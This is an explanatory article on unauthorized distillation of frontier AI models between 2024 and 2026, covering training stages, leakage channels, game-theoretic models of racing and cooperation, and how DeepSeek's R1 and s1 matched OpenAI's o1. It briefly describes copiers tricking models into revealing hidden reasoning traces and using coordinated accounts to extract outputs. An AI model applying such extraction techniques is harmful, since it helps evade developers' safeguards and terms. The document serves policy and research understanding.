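# Rapid copying of frontier AI models, 2024–2026, and how developers and governments responded

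## What is distillation, and how else do AI capabilities leak?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Developers have used it for about a decade to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Between 2024 and 2026, American and Chinese companies came into dispute over it. Rivals were matching frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, within months, and American developers attributed part of that speed to distillation without permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

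A rival can also steal a model, build on one that its developer gives away, read research papers, hire away staff or obtain restricted chips. Leakage means any flow of capability to a rival that the developer did not intend or was not paid for. What a rival gains from each channel depends on how developers build models.

### The stages of training

A language model consists of weights, billions of learned numbers that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most frontier developers keep the details of their training secret, so the clearest picture of training comes from an open project, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It published the data, code and intermediate versions of a 32-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

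The team first pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web. At each position in the text, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. In a shorter stage called midtraining, the team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. They deliberately included reasoning traces, or chains of thought, which are the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

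Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code or compares its numerical answer with the known solution. Training the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 47 days before post-training and nine days for it. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the cost of the research that led to the training recipe.

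A teacher model's output can enter at every stage of a student model's training. The online primer *Synthetic Data* describes how developers use models to rewrite messy web pages as clean, textbook-style passages for pretraining. Lambert, a post-training researcher who also worked on Olmo 3, places the main entry point later, in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, where datasets contain around a million prompts with high-quality answers (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). In preference tuning, a teacher can pick the better of two answers. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* estimates that this costs less than a cent, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human judgement. In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own attempts, and the teacher sets tasks or scores the attempts.

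### Matching probabilities and copying text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. A good image classifier that is shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between the probabilities of the wrong answers show how the classifier generalises, which the correct label alone does not. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained the student model on all of the teacher model's probabilities.

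Suppose the teacher gives each possible answer i a raw score vᵢ, and the student gives it a raw score zᵢ. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ for the teacher and qᵢ for the student:

pᵢ(T) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

L = α · T² · [ −Σᵢ pᵢ(T) · log qᵢ(T) ] + (1 − α) · [ −log qₖ(1) ]

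The first bracket is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second bracket penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct answer, k. α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each bracket. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the second.

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it takes the T-th root of the ratio between any two probabilities, which makes small probabilities larger relative to big ones. For example, a teacher might be nearly certain that a handwritten digit is a 2, and give one chance in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 gets about a third as much. The gradients from the first bracket shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps changes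 in temperature from altering the relative weight of the brackets.

One of their experiments shows how much a student can learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. They distilled a digit classifier without showing the student a single 3. After they corrected one number, the student's built-in bias against that digit, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

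For a language model, the same loss applies at every position in the text, and the possible answers are the whole vocabulary. The copier therefore needs the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert adds that teacher and student must also split text into tokens in the same way. A developer has the probabilities for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. An API, the paid interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, usually returns little besides text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as closed teachers of this kind.

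Training on text alone goes back to Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who worked on machine translation. The teacher writes out an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ to a prompt s, and the student trains on that answer as though it were the correct one:

L = −Σₜ log q(aₜ | s, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

This is the same loss function used in supervised fine-tuning, so the copier needs no special software. But the copier doesn't get what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities the teacher assigned to answers it did not give.

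Training on text alone has another weakness. The student learns only from passages the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, and one mistake can lead it into situations that training never covered. Lambert explains, by analogy with results on robots that learn from demonstrations, that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the answer's length. If the teacher instead scores each token the student writes, the error grows only in proportion to length. This is called on-policy distillation, and its standard form again requires the teacher's probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes an indirect substitute for outsiders in *Adversarial Distillation*. An outsider can train another model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that this model cannot tell apart from the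 teacher's. Still, API customers generally get a poorer form of distillation than the developer can use in-house.

### The teacher as grader and task writer

The think tank LawAI notes that people now use "distillation" to include using frontier models as judges in reinforcement learning, as well as training on a teacher's answers. Programs can't check the results of many tasks, such as writing a report. A strong model can instead write a rubric, a checklist with points for each item, and mark the student's attempts against it. The mark serves as the reward. Anthropic reported that requests it traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude this way. It also reported that copiers had Claude write tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. A copier can also submit its own model's reasoning to a frontier model for correction, a practice the Frontier Model Forum lists.

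Practitioners disagree about how much this helps. Lambert considers the strongest models too expensive to grade attempts on the scale that reinforcement learning demands, and the gain small because such grading is "messy". Lambert thinks DeepSeek made too few requests to have mattered much, and that they may have been a small experiment. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that copied text gives a model a starting point but the large gains come from reinforcement learning. The essay says the hard part of reinforcement learning is creating varied tasks and reliable checkers, which each developer has to build for itself. This argument is persuasive about copied answers but less so about copied tasks and rubrics, which directly address the bottleneck the essay identifies. Neither Lambert nor the essay offers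 measurements on that point.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the final answer to a hard mathematics problem, which may be a single number, has a few tokens to learn from and doesn't see how the answer was reached. The reasoning trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and checks, and each token is a training target. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that a distilled model tried several approaches and monitored its own progress more often than its base model or a model given only reinforcement learning. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the commercial reason to distill reasoning is that it is among the most expensive capabilities to develop.

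Developers of closed models therefore hide the traces and show customers a summary at most. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in a comparison by OpenAI, student models trained on exact traces from coding and defensive security work outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the result matches the experience of Lambert, who says data without the reasoning tokens is very hard to train on.

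Copiers can trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning trace. They can also ask it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, as Anthropic saw in the DeepSeek traffic, though this reconstruction may not match the original reasoning. Or they can use an open-weight teacher, whose full trace is visible to anyone who runs it.

### The channels of leakage

The channels below run from the one that transfers a whole model to the one that transfers only the means of making one.

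| Channel | What the copier gets | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, ready to run or modify | Chips to run it; data and methods for a successor |
| Outputs bought through an API | Text answers to the prompts it sends, sometimes with reasoning | A base model, good prompts, computing power, its own reinforcement learning |
| Open weights | A complete model, usually some months behind the frontier | Chips and further training |
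| Published papers | The recipe | Data, chips, engineers and whatever the paper leaves out |
| Staff who move | Know-how, including what failed | Data, code, chips and a team |
| Hardware reached through third countries | Computing power | Everything else |

Theft of a model's weights would be the most complete loss. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Olmo 3 is about 64 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, though frontier models are larger. The thief could run the model with its safeguards removed, and could also distil it by training another model to match its output probabilities. The thief would still lack the training data and the experience needed to build the next version.

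Someone who buys a model's outputs has much more work to do. Lambert says that fine-tuning on copied answers is only the first step in a long process, and that the copier must then generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Good prompts are often the hardest part to obtain. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. The open projects that publish their recipes, including Olmo, have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better.

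Developers release open weights on purpose, so these count as leakage only in the sense that the developer receives no payment. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) describes a family of reasoning models built from the outputs of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an unattributed explanation that DeepSeek supplies a near-frontier base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap through post-training. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers were also building products on Chinese open models by July 2026. For example, the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

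Techniques also spread in both directions through published papers. DeepSeek's R1 paper described how to get reasoning out of a base model through reinforcement learning alone, without copied traces. The Chinese company Xiaomi named a method for distilling several specialist teachers into one student, and Nvidia then used it for its flagship model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

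People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising ideas wasted months. Hardware differs from the other channels because a chip contains no one's model. Export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods go abroad, restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. A company may get round them by buying or renting the chips in another country. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs such chips. If so, getting them also helps a company distil other developers' models.

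### Ordinary distillation and the terms of use

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google trained the small open models in its Gemma 3 family using a large teacher model of its own. Alibaba's Qwen3 team distilled a large model into its small ones, which took roughly a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would have, and reported better results. Hugging Face found that by 2026 many developers were also using distillation to combine skills. DeepSeek, for example, trained a separate specialist model for each field, then distilled them all into DeepSeek-V4. In this approach, the teachers are usually the same size as the student.

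In a joint advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA condemned Chinese companies' conduct but called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). American companies have also copied each other. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (LawAI).

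The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Unauthorised distillation breaks the teacher model's terms of use, and companies that complain of it call it "adversarial" or "illicit". The Zyphra researcher's essay argues that the moral distinction is thin, because Western developers also "distil" from humans when they pay experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. But those experts agreed to the arrangement, and the dispute between the companies is about permission.

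Contractual limits on model use are hard to enforce because a single prohibited request looks the same as a permitted one. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which seems innocent until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A copier can also bypass the developer by buying conversations that other customers have already had with the model, and may never have accepted the developer's terms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct extraction.

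## Why might copying lead to cooperation, secrecy or racing?

A developer that expects rivals to copy its next model within months has less reason to hurry towards it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* applies this reasoning to a race between states for artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do most of what people can. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, it will soon have the same system. That reduces both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing, so both states have less reason to race. The post concludes that better security might encourage racing, but calls this only one plausible effect. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* describes the two extremes. If anyone could steal a trained model, nobody would have a commercial reason to pay for one, while if theft were impossible, whoever got there first could dominate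 everyone else.

Rivals with less motive to race still need a reason to cooperate. The mutual-vulnerability argument is that if neither side can keep a lead, both would do better to agree on limits than to keep spending money and taking risks for temporary leads.

### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a simple way to write this down. Writing at OpenAI, they treated safe development as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all take care but each gains by cutting corners. A company cooperates if

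p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here p is its estimate of the probability that the rival will cooperate. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the rival cooperates and d if both defect.

With invented payoffs of a = 5, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 2, defecting gives a company the higher payoff whatever its rival does. If the companies can copy each other, one that breaks the agreement soon loses its lead, so c falls to 4. One that keeps the agreement can copy what the other gained by cheating, so b rises to 1. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above one half. Game theorists call the original situation a Prisoner's Dilemma and the new one a Stag Hunt, which Askell and colleagues regard as easier to solve.

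The argument depends on four assumptions. The most important is that each company can copy the other. If company B can copy company A but A can't copy B, B still gets 8 for breaking the agreement, so B will break it. B must have something to lose, such as a valuable model of its own. Both companies must also prefer joint restraint to joint racing, and each must be able to see whether the other is keeping the agreement. Finally, copying must remove most of the lead. Stolen weights would do that, but distillation through an API might not, because it gives the copier much less.

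In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how dangerous a technology must be before two profit-seeking firms restrain themselves. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

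In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level cannot both hold capability to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. Between those values, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

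Their model does not include copying. Lowering α is a rough way to add it, since a firm keeps less of the profit from its advances when they soon reach its rival. At α = 1.5 the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.75, so permanent racing is no longer possible at a risk of 0.9, as it was before. Copying can therefore favour restraint, provided the firms already share a serious danger. With no danger, λ is zero and joint restraint fails for any α greater than β, so a shorter lead alone does not give firms a reason to slow down together.

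### How a smaller gap can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

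Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its safety level to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ / e

If the leader were any safer than this, the second team would gain by overtaking it. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster. If copying shrinks the lead to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%.

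Copying may also lower the enmity, e, because a loser who can copy the winner's system loses less. If copying halved both the lead and the enmity, safety would stay the same. The effect therefore depends on when the copying happens. Distillation during a race narrows the gap between the teams, whereas expecting to be able to steal the finished system lowers the stakes. The Effective Altruism Forum post discusses only the stakes.

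Cheap copying can also bring in more competitors. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an 80% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 90% with five teams, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the leader's research, and that a weak first-mover advantage would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But they think cooperation is harder between close competitors, since each has more to gain by not cooperating. They add that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies keep hurrying to stay ahead, especially when the gap is small.

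Experimental evidence suggests that a wide gap may not be safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave in the same way, a follower that can keep up by copying may feel less need to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, suggests that copying could instead increase risk when rivals are only moderately hostile. In that case, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which copying would help it do.

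### Secrecy

A developer can keep its work secret without anyone's agreement, so secrecy is an easier response to copying than a pact. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models two firms racing through two stages of research, where a firm that completes the first stage may hide its success. Earlier models assumed that a firm's early success also helps its rival, which learns from it. When firms can choose whether to disclose a success, knowledge reaches the rival only if one of them completes the first stage soon after the start.

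The information a developer withholds may include safety warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own system and must decide whether to report it. Advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival can infer from a warning that the laboratory has probably made progress. Suppose 20% of projects yield a dangerous finding, and 80% of those projects, but only 30% of the others, have passed a technical milestone. The rival would put the chance that the laboratory has passed it at 40% before a warning and 80% after one. If the rival still has time to catch up, it then has more reason to hurry, which gives the laboratory a reason not to report the finding.

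Secrecy also makes agreements harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. A developer that keeps its best models internal so that nobody can distil them lengthens the delay. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can also interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

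Yet their main result is that ignorance is safer. In the two-team race described above, the chance of disaster is 70% if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 80% if both teams know both capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model by allowing the less capable side to win by luck. They found that open information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Openness was safer than each side knowing only its own capability, except where small leads almost guaranteed victory. They cite the atomic bomb as an example of a race driven by ignorance. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing towards the bomb had he known that Germany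 would fail to build one.

Theft might provoke war as well as secrecy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people played out an AI race. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. The paper describes poor security as one of the most likely triggers of instability leading to war late in a race. This judgement is based on role-play and concerns thefts far more serious than distillation.

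### Why copying may favour smaller, faster releases

Copying can increase the pace of releases. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on research for a new model and earns $100 million for every month that no rival matches it. A 12-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, for a net gain of $600 million. If copying cuts the lead to four months, the model brings in $400 million and the developer loses $200 million.

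The developer could instead take smaller steps that cost $250 million each. Suppose rivals can match a small step in four months through their own research, so copying doesn't shorten the developer's lead, and the developer also earns $100 million a month until they do. Each step then makes a profit of $150 million.

| Plan for one year | Research cost | Net gain without copying | Net gain with copying |
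|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | $600 million | $600 million | −$200 million |
| Three small steps | $750 million | $450 million | $450 million |

Copying changes the developer's best strategy from one large step to three small ones. The developer then releases models three times as often and spends a quarter more on research.

The result depends on the small steps selling well. A step that earned less than $62.5 million a month would lose money over a four-month lead, and one that copiers could match in under two and a half months would lose money even at $100 million a month. In either case, the developer would have to protect its work better or invest less.

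A developer whose model is copied might also compete with the copies directly. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a small firm that distils a larger firm's model and undercuts its price. The larger firm can respond by distilling its own model ("self-distillation"). The paper also finds that distillation can benefit users by raising the quality of the models on sale.

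### Why a follower might refuse a pact

Now suppose the leader in this example proposes a pact under which neither company copies the other. The follower can match the leader's large model for $10 million by copying it, or for $600 million through its own research, so signing would cost the follower at least $590 million. The follower refuses, because in return it would get only the leader's promise not to copy its models, which are not worth copying.

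The leader can't afford to buy its consent either. A pact would let the leader return to the large step and make $600 million a year instead of $450 million, so the leader would pay at most $150 million a year for it.

The follower would reconsider the pact if it had a lead of its own to protect. If the leader could copy one of the follower's models, and this would cost the follower eight months of extra sales at $75 million a month, the pact would save the follower $600 million, slightly more than it gives up. A penalty for copying could also work if the follower expected to lose more than $590 million in fines, customers or access to chips. Better defences would help too, by making copying more expensive. If copying cost the follower $500 million, the pact would cost it only $100 million, and the leader could afford to compensate it.

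A follower may acquire something worth protecting by getting better at copying. Grunfeld, an economist at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, discusses the finding that firms must do their own research to make use of other firms' research. Economists call the ability to use outside research absorptive capacity. A company that builds it up may start to produce original work that others want. But a follower that gives away its weights has already given up much of what a no-copying agreement would protect. It might reject such an agreement but sign one on safety, because it might fear an AI disaster as much as the leader does.

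A cash deal may fail even at a price that suits both sides. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between states in which a leader tries to persuade a laggard to stay out. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't re-enter the race. The laggard foresees this and declines the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

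Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor it. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. They point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. Distillation weakens such a bargain because a laggard that can already copy the leader's discoveries has less reason to give up anything for them.

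### Two kinds of cooperation

The mutual-vulnerability argument predicts cooperation between rivals, meaning agreed restraint or shared rules that include the side accused of copying. Companies whose models are copied might instead cooperate defensively against the copiers, by exchanging information about suspicious accounts or jointly asking their government for sanctions. Such defensive cooperation doesn't support the argument, because it requires neither mutual vulnerability nor the copiers' consent.

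Defensive cooperation could make agreement between rivals easier or harder. It could make a follower more willing to bargain by raising the cost of copying, as in the example above. But it could also extend the leader's lead and so make winning the race more valuable.

Cooperation does not necessarily slow research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that each benefit from the other's research without paying for it. Firms that cooperate on research while still competing for customers spend more on research than firms that don't cooperate if enough of the benefit spills over, and less if little does. In this model, large spillovers give rivals a reason to do more research together, so an agreement to restrain research needs another motive, such as fear of a shared disaster.

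### How to tell whether copying caused a response

Companies and governments had many reasons to change course between 2024 and 2026, including commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China. Three questions help to separate the effect of copying from the rest:

1. Did the response follow the episode of copying or rapid matching?
2. Did the people responsible give copying as their reason?
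3. Was the response already under way?

Timing alone is weak evidence that copying caused a response, because new models and new policies appeared so often that almost any response followed some episode of copying. A stated reason is stronger evidence, though companies and officials may cite copying to win support for something they already wanted, or not mention it when it did influence them. The stated reason should also refer to copying in particular, not just to a rival's rapid progress, which could have come from the rival's own research. If a policy was already under way, copying can explain at most a change in its speed, scope or severity, and there should be a visible difference between the plan before the episode and what people did after it.

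## How did rivals match the first reasoning models within months?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores kept rising with more of this training or more time to reason. It did not publish the method. It also showed users only a summary of each trace, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

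DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model four months later, in January 2025. The scores below come from OpenAI's launch post and DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers took the figures for the December version of o1 from OpenAI's reports because they found it hard to reach that model's API from mainland China.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
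|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (contest mathematics, mostly easier) | 85.5% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

R1 had caught up with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after its training. R1 solved 75% and o1 80%, so R1 had not simply memorised old contest problems. R1 was still behind elsewhere. It scored 30% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, against o1's 47%, and 53% on the Aider test of code editing, against o1's 62%.

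DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before January. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes distilling reasoning from an R1-series model into V3, the company's general-purpose chat model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the pretrained model underlying V3. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and each had an answer that software could check. Training repeated these steps:

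1. The model receives a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer. It makes 16 attempts.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct mathematics answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second check confirms that the reasoning and the answer are in the right format.
3. The software compares each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

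Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek calls this algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization. The usual alternative trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Comparing attempts within a group makes that model unnecessary.

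R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so the model had learned to check its work without being directly rewarded for doing so. But its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

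To make a usable product, DeepSeek built a starting set of a few thousand examples. It collected correct and readable traces from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. People then checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this set produced a model that followed instructions better than R1-Zero but solved only 59% of the AIME problems. A round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74%.

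DeepSeek then had this improved model attempt a large collection of problems and kept about 600,000 correct, readable solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some from V3's fine-tuning data. To produce R1, it fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples and then applied more reinforcement learning, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

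### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, without any reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 29% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o.

The company also tested whether a smaller model could do as well through its own reinforcement learning. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, programming and science questions. That model reached 47% on the AIME, close to the 50% of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team had released in 2024. The version distilled from R1 reached 73%, and scored 3 to 17 percentage points higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning on the other three tests.

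Reinforcement learning can only reward good solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and a small model produces few of them on hard problems. A teacher's traces supply them directly. DeepSeek's early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion weights fit this explanation, since the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and didn't become more accurate. For a developer with a modest base model and access to a strong teacher's traces, copying was cheaper and better. But this comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that advancing the frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

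### The small replications of early 2025

University researchers soon showed how few reasoning traces a student model needs. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace and answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned the traces. They discarded badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

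Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of the Qwen model, the 59,000 calls to Gemini and the team's other experiments. To make the model reason for longer, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its trace whenever it was about to stop, which often led it to correct an error. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

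Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with two other small replications, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B. The table adds DeepSeek's experiments on the 32-billion-weight model.

| Model | Source of its reasoning training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 examples from QwQ | 43.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run | Its own attempts | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
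| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 examples from R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI's undisclosed method | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

The s1 model beat o1-preview at mathematics but did not match o1, R1 or DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On science questions it was about 14 percentage points behind o1-preview and 18 behind o1. Small differences on the AIME, a mathematics exam, mean little because it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

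Only 54% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions were correct, and training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. The student therefore can't have learned much new mathematics from the traces. It more likely learned to use what it already had from pretraining, by working at length and checking itself, so this kind of copying is cheap only for someone who already has a good base model.

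### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's reply

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, which would breach its terms of service. In a more guarded formal statement, reported in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), the company said it knew that Chinese groups were trying to replicate American models but was still "reviewing" the signs that pointed to DeepSeek. The technology news site AIN (2025) reported that OpenAI declined to give further details. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" in a Fox News interview quoted in ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*.

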